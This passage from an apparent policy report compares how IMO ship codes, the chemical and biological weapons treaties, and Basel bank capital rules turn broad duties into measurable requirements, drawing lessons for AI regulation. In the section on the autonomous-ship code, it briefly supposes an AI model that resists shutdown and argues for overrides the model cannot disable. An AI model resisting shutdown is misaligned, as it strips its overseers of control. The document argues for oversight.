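Later audits have found problems. The first audit of the Indonesian society BKI found ten non-conformities. A follow-up audit in 2025 concluded that BKI had corrected all ten, but one government disputed the correction concerning the standard wave data that designers use in calculations like the one above. The government argued that BKI still seemed to be using a newer version of the data without having documented how the change would affect its rules.

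The choice of data matters because assuming milder waves would reduce the calculated damage and allow lighter structures. IMO approved the audit in May 2026 but asked the auditors to explain their conclusion on this point. At the same session, it confirmed that the rules of all 14 societies in a separate audit still complied, although BKI had to submit a plan to correct another non-conformity. Ten years after the first results, some delegations also asked whether the auditors' recommendations are binding.

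The audit checks rulebooks rather than the ships built under them, so a ship can still leave the yard with bad welds. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's own risk model before they let the bank rely on it. An AI regulator could check a developer's test methods against published requirements before accepting their results, but it would first have to write requirements precise enough that a method could fail them.

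### Who checks the ships

The country that registers a ship, called the flag state, is legally responsible for the ship's safety. Many flag states authorise classification societies to inspect ships and issue certificates for them. The societies keep surveyors in ports around the world, which a small country could not afford to do itself.

Shipowners pay the classification society that surveys their ships and can switch to another one, so a strict surveyor may lose the society a customer. Flag states have a similar problem, because they earn fees from registration and owners can choose a more lenient flag.

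The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts found the Italian classification society RINA criminally liable for pollution because it had been negligent in renewing the ship's certificate, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. Reputation also restrains the societies, since insurers and cargo owners may avoid a ship with a certificate they don't trust. Outside auditors of AI companies would face much the same pressure from clients if each developer could choose, pay and replace its own auditor.

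Port states provide a check that the owner does not choose. Their inspectors can board a foreign ship, examine its certificates and equipment, and detain it until the owner fixes a dangerous fault. A day in port can cost the owner tens of thousands of dollars, so detention is expensive even without a fine.

Groups of countries coordinate these inspections. Under the Paris Memorandum, which covers Europe and Canada, inspectors have carried out about 17,000 inspections a year in recent years. They found at least one deficiency in about half of them and detained the ship in roughly 3–4%, or about 500 to 700 cases a year. Inspectors choose riskier ships more often, so these rates would probably be lower across the whole fleet.

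The group also publishes the detention records of flags and classification societies, and a poor record brings more frequent inspections. This weakens the incentive to choose a lenient certifier, because the owner may lose in port the money saved on the survey. AI has no exact equivalent of a port, but a government could inspect a foreign model before letting companies sell it in its market, as the European Union can.

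### Audits of governments

IMO also audits its member states, as ICAO does. The audits were voluntary at first and became mandatory in 2016. Auditors examine how each state carries out its duties as a flag, port and coastal state. Common findings include national laws that lag behind IMO's rules, too few qualified staff, and weak supervision of the classification societies that act for the state.

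The first of these findings shows a limit of tacit acceptance. A government may accept an amendment by not objecting to it, yet do nothing to prepare for it. The amendment may then enter into force internationally while the flag state has no law that applies it to its own ships.

Weaknesses that auditors find can still be awaiting collective discussion four years later. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee received summaries of 11 audits completed between 2022 and 2024, and passed them to a sub-committee for study.

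### Detail in stages for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships, which applies from 1 July but does not bind governments. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code is meant to integrate "AI-enabled and remotely operated" ships safely, with the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Regulators of frontier AI lack such a reference point because they have no older, acceptably safe kind of frontier model to compare with.

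The second part of the code contains both prescriptive and goal-based text, although the committee calls the first two parts prescriptive and the third goal-based. Under the second part, operators should keep logged data for at least 30 days, and exactly one human master should be responsible for the ship at any time. Systems should also be "robust", but that part includes no test of robustness.

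The code sets the format for describing a ship's operating limits but leaves the numbers to the operator. The operator describes the conditions in which the ship can sail safely, including limits on wind, visibility and traffic. The template gives the example of no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles. The flag state must approve the operator's figures. If the ship leaves these limits, it must enter a fallback state that the designers have defined in advance and that inspectors can test.

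The third part states a goal and then the performance expected to meet it. For navigation, the goal is safe navigation, and people must be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control it. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. The Paris Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms for AI models has none of this detail. Independence would be especially useful for AI models, because a model that malfunctions or resists shutdown should not be able to disable the override.

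IMO plans to collect evidence from ships that use the code, then write a mandatory version, adopt it by 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Training rules are general provisions now and will become guidance during the trial period, then binding standards. Developing countries have warned that they lack the expertise to supervise such ships, and several delegations want the trial to take this into account.

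The schedule may slip. The working group ran out of time to design the trial in May, so the committee asked for proposals for its December session. Several delegations called the dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The group kept 2030 as its target for adoption but acknowledged that it might have to reconsider that date. The road map also includes a review of whether the mandatory code is mature enough to take effect in 2032.

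## Chemical and biological weapons treaties

Arms inspectors often have to judge why somebody owns a chemical or a microbe, because the same substance may be a weapon, a medicine or a raw material. Two treaties deal with this problem in very different amounts of detail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons in a few pages and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains a similar ban but adds lists of chemicals, yearly limits by weight and about 100 pages of rules on verification. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency, carries out the inspections.

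| Question | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound, and when? | States that join, at all times | States that join, at all times; national laws extend the duties to companies |
| What must they do? | Never make or keep biological weapons; destroy any they have | The same for chemical weapons; also declare stocks and certain factories |
| How do inspectors measure? | No agreed method | Yearly weight of each listed chemical, with samples and records |
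| What is the limit? | Whatever a peaceful purpose justifies | The same test, plus fixed weights that trigger declaration and inspection |
| By what deadline? | Nine months to destroy stocks | 30 days for first declarations; 10 years to destroy stocks |
| What evidence goes to whom? | Yearly returns to other states, which the treaty itself does not require | Declarations to the OPCW |
| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | No inspectors; complaints go to the UN Security Council | OPCW inspectors; states can lose rights, and grave cases go to the UN |
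| How does the text change? | By amendments that bind only states that accept them | Technical annexes change if no state objects within 90 days; the main text is much harder to amend |

The biological treaty's complaint procedure is weak because the Security Council's permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States supported weapons research in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the Council did not open one.

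### A ban that depends on purpose

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. This test is known as the general-purpose criterion.

Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army packs it into barrels to drop on a town. Quantity can also reveal the purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent, so a large tank of it would be hard to justify.

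The biological treaty uses the same test. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report on the treaty's meetings, points out that the treaty covers pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. In August 2026 the chair of those meetings, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A treaty that banned only listed germs would not cover such viruses until states added them to the list.

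Inspectors cannot see intent, and a definition based on it does not tell factory managers which chemicals to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, which set out what companies must declare and where inspectors should look. The treaty says the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a chemical missing from them may escape routine inspection, but the ban still covers it. This allows the lists to stay short enough for inspectors to manage. An AI framework could similarly keep a general safety duty alongside its capability thresholds, to cover dangers its drafters had not foreseen.

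### From a factory's output to an inspection

Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which have been used as weapons and have little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not produce them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals may be bulk products. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

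Schedules 2 and 3 each have a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the limits for each schedule in *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*.

| Chemicals | What counts | Declare above, per year | Open to inspection above, per year |
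|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production only | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Suppose a factory used 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical three years ago, has used 4 tonnes a year since, and expects to use 4 tonnes next year. It must file a declaration because 4 tonnes is above the 1-tonne declaration threshold. It is also open to inspection because the Schedule 2 rules cover the previous three calendar years, and its use in the first of those years was above the 10-tonne inspection threshold. A year later, the 12-tonne year no longer counts, and the factory only has to declare.

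A second factory makes 150 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical every year. It must declare this production, but inspectors do not routinely visit because it is below the 200-tonne limit. If it bought and used the 150 tonnes instead of making them, it would not have to declare its plant, because only production counts for Schedule 3. The limits reflect how dangerous a chemical is and how common it is in ordinary industry, which is why the factory that once used 12 tonnes can expect inspectors and this one cannot.

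The treaty sets deadlines as well as quantities for both factories. Their governments must send figures for the past year to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of that year, and plans for the coming year at least 60 days before it starts. If a factory adds an activity later, its government must declare it at least five days before the activity begins.

For a Schedule 2 site, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, and its inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the factory's records with its declaration, check that nobody has diverted the chemical to a banned use, and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A Schedule 3 inspection is lighter. The OPCW gives 120 hours' notice, inspectors may stay for up to 24 hours, and they see records only if the government agrees.

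Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals may also have to file declarations and accept inspections. The UK government (2016) explains in guidance for companies that these plants matter because their equipment is so versatile. NACWC's *Thresholds*, a page by India's national authority for the treaty, lists the threshold for inspection as 200 tonnes a year.

Even sites above the limits may rarely be inspected. For Schedule 3 sites and these other plants together, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 declared sites would have at most 8 inspections a year, or one per site every 12.5 years on average. With 1,000 sites, the cap of 20 would apply and the average wait would be 50 years. Software helps choose the sites at random, so a factory cannot be sure it will avoid inspection, but a company planning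 to cheat might accept the risk.

The treaty also left some detail unfinished. It generally exempts mixtures that contain little of a listed chemical, but it left states to agree later on what counts as little. They didn't agree on this for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009, twelve years after the treaty took effect. Until then, two countries could treat the same mixture differently and both claim to comply.

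### Adding Novichok to the lists

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Novichoks were not on any schedule, but using one to poison a person was already illegal under the general-purpose criterion, so Britain could call the attack a violation without first changing the treaty.

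Listing the agents still had a practical effect, because the specific rules for Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to a laboratory's stock of Novichok before 2020. Those rules require each state to declare the facilities that make such chemicals, open them to inspection and keep no more than one tonne of the chemicals in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding chemicals to Schedule 1(A) on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia made a rival proposal to add other chemicals. For technical changes, the treaty's 41-member Executive Council issues a recommendation, which takes effect unless a state objects within 90 days. This is like tacit acceptance in shipping, except that a single objection stops the recommendation from taking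 effect. According to CBW Events (2019), Russia objected to the Council's recommendation on the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to its recommendation on the Russian one.

An objection moves the decision to the annual conference of all member states, which can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Russia suggested changes to its own proposal, the United States and Britain reacted favourably, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its objection to the Western proposal after other states accepted Russia's alternative.

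The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first update to the lists since the treaty took effect in 1997. Most of the entries describe families of related chemicals, which makes it harder to evade the list by slightly altering a molecule. A much faster procedure existed, but it worked only if no member objected, and Britain had blamed one of the members for the attack in which the agent was used.

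Changing the main text would have been even harder. More than half of all the members must vote for an amendment, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. In aviation and shipping, too, the technical detail is easier to change than the main text.

### Attempts to add detail to the biological treaty

In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year, including on their highest-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They extended these confidence-building measures in 1991 to include vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The measures specify what to report, on standard forms, and set an annual deadline of 15 April. But the treaty does not require states to submit the forms, and nobody has a mandate to check them.

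Fewer than half the members took part in any year until around 2020. Returns first passed 100 in 2023, a little over half the membership. Better participation helps, but even a complete set of forms would show only what each government chose to write, and a country with a secret programme could leave it out.

From 1995, states tried to add binding verification by negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would have required declarations from certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to them, and set up investigations of suspected violations. A negotiating text by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) put square brackets around the many points still in dispute. It proposed that each state submit its first declaration "not later than [60] days" after the protocol took effect. It also bracketed the word "verification" in the protocol's name and the organisation that would receive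 the declarations.

By early 2001 the chair had produced a compromise text of the protocol, about 200 pages long. That July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that further changes could not rescue it. He gave three main reasons. The protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance, since illegal work could take place at undeclared sites. It would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons. And visits could expose commercial secrets and sensitive biodefence work. The United States also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment.

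The first two objections have some merit, because inspectors who found nothing at a declared vaccine factory might give false comfort about a hidden one. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same weakness, and the United States had ratified it four years earlier. Many US allies thought an imperfect protocol would be better than none, but the talks ended without a treaty.

States put verification back on the agenda only in December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the BWC. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and international cooperation. The US government welcomed the decision as a step forward in a statement that EIN Presswire republished as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

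The group works by consensus, and its progress has been slow. By the end of its December 2025 session, states had agreed on around half of the draft report, according to CBW Events (2025). By the end of August 2026 they had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that even the formal agreement was provisional. If states did not adopt the whole report, they would not be bound by the parts they had agreed on. The August session adopted only a short procedural report, and the group's last session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December.

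The percentage also makes the result look closer than it is. The report would not create a verification system. Members broadly agree that it should lead to another group on compliance and verification, which would start after a conference in 2027, but they still disagree about what that group may discuss. The United States wanted verification to focus on the articles that ban weapons and require their destruction. Other countries wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share technology. American delegates also questioned a reference to "legally-binding" measures.

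Ambiguous wording also caused trouble. At two earlier conferences, states had encouraged one another to report on cooperation "at least biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. The phrase had been in the English text since 2011. In August 2026 delegates checked the versions in the other five official languages and found that they all meant every two years.

### Why one treaty has the detail and the other does not

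Dual use makes inspections harder to interpret but does not rule them out, though it is commonly cited as a reason the Biological Weapons Convention lacks them. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and the microbes studied in a hospital may be the ones a weapons maker wants. Chemicals have the same problem, yet states agreed on rules for those in Schedule 3, which have large civilian markets and could also help somebody make a weapon.

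Commercial secrecy is also only a partial explanation. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. Chemical companies had similar worries but helped governments test inspection methods in the late 1980s, and the resulting treaty contains many protections for them. For example, a factory making a Schedule 3 chemical reports its output only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Inspectors can enter sensitive areas under "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment or limit what they see, and a separate annex governs confidential information. Biotechnology companies may have more to lose, since a valuable product can be the organism itself and a tiny sample could reveal it. That would justify stricter limits on sampling, but it does not explain why there are no declarations.

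A better explanation for the missing numbers is that organisms multiply and chemicals don't. A yearly limit on a chemical shows roughly how much somebody could turn into weapons. But a bacterium that divides once an hour could in theory have about 17 million descendants after a day (2²⁴ = 16,777,216), so a government could destroy its stock before an inspection and grow a new one from a small sample. A limit of 100 kg a year would therefore be of little use to an inspector.

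Toxins are a useful test of this argument because both treaties cover them and, although they come from living organisms, they cannot reproduce. The chemical treaty lists ricin and saxitoxin on Schedule 1, which subjects them to limits and inspections, while the biological treaty applies only its general ban to them. Growth therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the treaties. Even for living agents, a verification system does not have to count kilograms. The failed protocol would have based declarations on the type of site, such as a high-security laboratory or a vaccine factory.

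Timing and politics help explain why the chemical treaty includes inspections and the biological treaty does not. When states negotiated the biological treaty, the Soviet Union refused to accept foreign inspectors. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its military doubted their usefulness, so it could accept a ban without inspections. Negotiators left chemical weapons for a later treaty because armies valued them more and wanted proof that rivals had disarmed. They finished the chemical treaty in 1992, after Soviet leaders had accepted on-site inspection and the Cold War had ended.

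The current negotiations also suggest that politics matters a great deal, because several disputes do not depend on biology. CBW Events describes sanctions and export restrictions as probably the most difficult issue before the working group. States have also argued about who may donate to a cooperation fund and whether later bodies must decide by consensus.

The most plausible explanation is that the biological treaty has no weight limits because of the nature of living agents, and no inspectors or mandatory declarations because of politics. Two treaties are too few to measure how much each cause contributed.

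### Violations under the detailed treaty

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified that states in the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The treaty's original deadline was 2007. Members extended it to 2012, and Russia and the United States missed the extended date, but inspectors could measure the delay because states had declared how much they held and had a date for destroying it.

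Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but did not declare its whole programme. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018. Chlorine is not on any schedule, so the chlorine attacks were violations only because of the general-purpose criterion. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, including its vote, but President Bashar al-Assad's government had still not revealed the rest of the programme when it fell in December 2024.

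In its October 2026 *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed the return of Syria's rights and the destruction of 42 munitions that August. It added that Syria still had to destroy the remnants of Assad's programme and that investigators had yet to identify those responsible for past attacks. Weapons therefore remained in Syria for almost thirteen years after it joined one of the most detailed arms control treaties.

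In the same statement, Britain accuses Russia of repeated violations. It says Russia used Novichok in a 2018 attack in Britain that led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, and again in 2020 against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin not on the schedules. It also accuses Russia of systematically using riot control agents in Ukraine, which the treaty allows for policing but bans as a method of warfare. Russia denies using chemical weapons. Britain also cites reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan and asks the Sudanese government to finish its own investigation.

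More detailed thresholds would have done little about most of these cases. Routine inspectors visit declared sites, and a government with a secret weapons programme does not declare it. The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to search a suspected site in another country at short notice. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A request accuses another government, which is a serious diplomatic step, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

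The list of violations does not show that the simpler treaty works better. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, and Russia's president acknowledged it only in 1992. CBW Events argues that the biological treaty has nevertheless played a major part in keeping such weapons from spreading widely. That may be right, but the treaty has no inspectors, so nobody can be sure how well its members have complied.

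## Bank capital rules

Bank capital rules contain far more numbers than either weapons treaty, and many critics think they contain too many. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published its first international agreement on capital in 1988, which ran to 30 pages. The rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009 ran to 616 pages, and by then some regulators thought the extra detail had made it harder to tell a safe bank from a dangerous one.

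Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, which the bank does not have to repay. Suppose a bank lends out 100, using 92 borrowed from depositors and others and 8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the bank still has 95 and can repay the 92, but if they fail to repay 10, it has only 90 and cannot repay in full. Shareholders often prefer a bank with little capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money, and deposit insurers or taxpayers may bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

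### From 30 pages to 616

Before 1988, some countries compared a bank's capital with its total assets, while others weighted the assets by type. The first Basel accord, Basel I, set a common minimum of 8%. According to the Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, the accord was meant to stop countries from competing to have the weakest standards.

The 8% applied to risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts towards the requirement. Basel I had only five weights. Bonds issued by rich countries' governments generally had a weight of zero, most home mortgages 50%, and ordinary company loans 100%. Haldane and Madouros, two Bank of England officials, noted in their 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee* that a banker could work out the requirement with pad and pen.

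The risk weights required as much capital for a loan to a struggling company as for a loan to a thriving one, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to the struggling company without raising more capital. Banks also exploited gaps in the definitions. A promise to lend for up to a year needed no capital, so they sold promises lasting 364 days.

The Committee responded by letting banks use their own models, first for trading risks in 1996 and then for loans in Basel II, which it agreed in 2004. Under the advanced approach to loans, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan it would lose if the borrower did. A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. Like AI developers that test their own models, banks now produced the measurements used to regulate them, though supervisors had to approve the banks' models first. The Committee intended the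 models to give lower capital requirements, as a reward for banks that improved their risk management.

Basel II had 347 pages, and Basel III, agreed in 2010, brought the total to 616. That total includes the parts of Basel II still in use and new subjects such as whether a bank has enough cash to survive a run, so it overstates how much more complicated the risk weights became. But Haldane and Madouros estimate that the number of calculations a large bank had to make also rose, from fewer than ten to several million. National rules grew even faster than the Basel text. The rules implementing Basel I ran to 18 pages in the United States and 13 in Britain, while those for Basel III ran to more than 1,000 in each country.

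The rules are still long. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (2026), one part of the current framework, has 217 pages, about seven times as many as Basel I.

### How a model lowers the requirement

Take a book of company loans worth 100. With the fixed weight of 100%, the bank needs:

100 × 100% × 8% = 8

If the bank's own model produces an average weight of 40%, it needs:

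100 × 40% × 8% = 3.2

Required capital falls by 4.8, or 60%, although the loans are the same. The bank could instead keep its capital of 8 and lend 250 rather than 100. If 4% of the loans then went bad and the bank recovered nothing from them, it would lose 10 and be insolvent. With the original 100 of loans, the same loss rate would cost it 4, leaving half its capital.

The lower weight may be right, since 8 may be more than the bank needs if the borrowers are unusually reliable. But a small change in the model has a large effect. The formula makes the risk weight proportional to the share of a loan that the bank expects to lose after a default, so lowering this estimate from 45% to 30% cuts the weight by a third and the bank's requirement from 3.2 to about 2.1. If few such borrowers have ever defaulted, a supervisor has little evidence for rejecting the new estimate.

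In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for a large credit portfolio run from London, after the portfolio had contributed to breaches of risk limits. The new model roughly halved the reported risk. The bank later found errors in the model and stopped using it, and the portfolio lost about $6 billion. The case involved trading risk rather than ordinary loans.

### Different weights for the same borrowers

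The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tested how much the models' results differ and found that average risk weights for credit ranged from 11% to 62% at 67 large banks. A bank that mostly lends to governments should have a lower average than one that lends to small companies, so this range alone does not show that any bank was wrong. The Committee concluded that real differences in risk explained up to three-quarters of the variation.

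To isolate the rest, it gave 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of governments, banks and large companies. Each bank supplied its estimates for the borrowers it had exposure to. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the estimates of loss after default was spread over 25 to 35 percentage points. One bank might expect to lose 20% of a loan and another 45%. If they agreed on the chance of default, the second bank would need more than twice as much capital for the same loan.

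The Committee then estimated how much these differences affected a capital ratio of 10%. At 22 of the 32 banks, using the group's median weights would have changed the ratio by less than one percentage point. At the most extreme banks it would have changed by as much as two points, up or down, so a bank reporting 10% might have been no safer than another reporting 8%.

These estimates assume that the listed borrowers were typical of each bank's wider lending to governments, banks and companies, but those borrowers accounted for less than 10% of the average bank's corporate lending. The study does not show that banks deliberately chose low figures. Large companies and governments rarely default, so banks had little data on defaults, and some relied on expert judgement or records from medium-sized companies. The Committee stresses that an outlier is not necessarily wrong, since nobody knows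 the true risk.

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) found similar differences in trading when 15 banks calculated the risk of the same made-up portfolios. About a quarter of the variation in results for one diversified portfolio came from extra multipliers that supervisors had imposed on particular banks. Supervisors usually did not make these multipliers public, so an investor comparing two banks could not know that one had a stricter supervisor. The committee's follow-up study found that banks typically disagreed more about complex positions.

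Comparing banks' trading models on shared portfolios is now a routine check in Europe. EBA (2026), a report by the European Banking Authority, makes this comparison to look for outliers and records what national supervisors did about them.

### Which ratio predicted failure

Haldane and Madouros tested whether the detailed measure had at least given better warning of the crisis. They studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government intervention. They compared two pre-crisis measures, the risk-weighted capital ratio and the leverage ratio, which divides capital by unweighted total assets.

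The risk-weighted ratios of the banks that failed did not differ significantly from those of the survivors. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference significant at the 1% level. The simpler leverage ratio was therefore the better warning sign, even though the models behind the risk-weighted ratios were meant to capture these banks' complicated assets.

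One explanation is that the models had too many parameters and too little historical data. A typical credit model used 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to include one crisis. Haldane and Madouros illustrate the problem with artificial asset prices generated by a known formula. With less than about two years of data, a simpler model forecast the size of price swings better than the true formula, because there was too little data to estimate all of the true formula's parameters reliably. The true formula needed more than 400 years of data to outperform the simpler model.

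The result for large banks comes from a single crisis, and whether a government rescues a bank depends partly on politics. Aikman et al. later found that simple indicators often predicted the failure of large banks better than complex ones, but some of them had also worked on the research behind the speech, so their study is not a fully independent check.

Haldane and Madouros also found the opposite in a different group. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. Small banks' risks may be easier to measure. The other possible explanation, less favourable to simple rules, is that the minimum leverage ratio American banks already had to meet encouraged them to buy riskier assets, whose added risk the ratio did not measure.

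### What a simple ratio misses

Under a 3% leverage ratio, a bank with $100 in government bonds must have $3 of capital, the same as a bank with $100 in speculative property loans. The first bank could swap its bonds for property loans, earn more interest and still comply. If many banks did this, the ratio would become a worse guide to which banks were likely to fail.

Kwak (2012) describes the wider debate as mostly a "shouting match over broad principles", in which one side trusts simple rules because they are easier to monitor and harder to game, and the other thinks a complicated world needs complicated rules. Basel I supports both sides, because its risk weights were simple enough to check by hand but banks still gamed them.

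Using both ratios makes the rules harder to game. A bank that lowers its risk weights may still have too little capital for its total assets, while a bank that buys riskier assets needs more capital under the risk-weighted ratio. Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to give the two ratios more equal standing. They also thought a 3% leverage ratio was too low, and calculated that about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms in the crisis.

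### Two backstops

The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) reports that investors and others lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the financial crisis. Basel III introduced an international leverage ratio with a minimum of 3%. In 2017 the Committee added a higher minimum for the largest banks and an output floor, which limits how much any bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models.

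The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) sets the floor at 72.5%. A bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approach, which uses weights that regulators set. If the standardised weight for the earlier loan book is 100%, the four calculations are:

| Rule | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
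| Standardised weight | 100 × 100% × 8% | 8 |
| Bank's own model | 100 × 40% × 8% | 3.2 |
| Output floor | 100 × 72.5% × 8% | 5.8 |
| Leverage ratio | 100 × 3% | 3 |

The bank has to meet the highest requirement that applies to it, so with the model and both backstops it needs 5.8. Using the model now saves it 2.2, or 27.5%, instead of 4.8. The leverage ratio makes no difference here because the requirement under the model is already above 3. Without the floor, the leverage ratio would matter if the model's risk weight fell below 37.5%. The example is simplified, because the floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets rather than to each loan book, and fewer kinds of capital count toward the leverage ratio than toward the 8% requirement.

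The floor limits the damage from a bad model but does not simplify the rules, because the bank has to do the standardised calculation as well as run its model. Haldane and Madouros made this objection to floors in 2012 and argued that only removing internal models would simplify the rules.

### From the Committee's text to national law

The Basel Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to European Sources Online. It has no power to bind any bank, so its standards take effect in a jurisdiction only when that jurisdiction puts them into law. In the United States, three federal agencies propose a rule, collect comments and issue a final version. The EU has to pass legislation, while in Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, writes most of the rules.

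Basel standards are easier to put into practice because the people who agree on them often run the agencies that will apply them, and no parliament has to ratify a treaty first. Countries with large markets have also put pressure on others. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint capital standard, which raised the prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. This gave Japan and other countries a strong reason to negotiate a common text, and Basel I followed the next year.

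| Question | The Basel framework's answer |
|---|---|
| Who is bound, and when? | Internationally active banks, once their jurisdiction adopts the text |
| What must they do? | Fund enough of their assets with capital |
| How do banks measure? | With standardised weights or models that supervisors approve |
| What is the limit? | 8% of risk-weighted assets and 3% leverage, plus extra buffers |
| By what deadline? | The Committee sets a start date, which members often miss |
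| What evidence goes to whom? | Regular returns to supervisors and some figures to the public |
| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | National supervisors, who can demand more capital or restrict dividends |
| How does the text change? | The Committee agrees a revision, and each jurisdiction then changes its own rules |

### Nine years after the 2017 agreement

Members were supposed to start applying the 2017 reforms in January 2022 and phase in the floor over five years. The Committee moved the start to 2023 because of the pandemic, and the largest jurisdictions missed that date.

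The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025. Its output floor started at 50% and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, though some concessions will last longer. The EU has postponed the new rules on trading risk at least twice, first to 2026 and then to 2027, partly so that its banks would not face stricter rules than their American rivals. ICMA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)* recounts that the Committee originally agreed those rules in January 2016, for use from 2019. Britain's main start date is January 2027, and its rules on internal trading models are due to follow a year later.

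US regulators have moved from trying to raise bank capital requirements to trying to lower them. Schroeder (2026), in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, reports that a 2023 plan would have raised capital requirements by as much as 20% for some banks, but the industry campaigned against it and the agencies never finished it. On 19 March 2026 they proposed a replacement that would lower requirements for the largest banks by 4.8%. *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports cuts of 5.2% for the next tier of banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. As of June these were still proposals.

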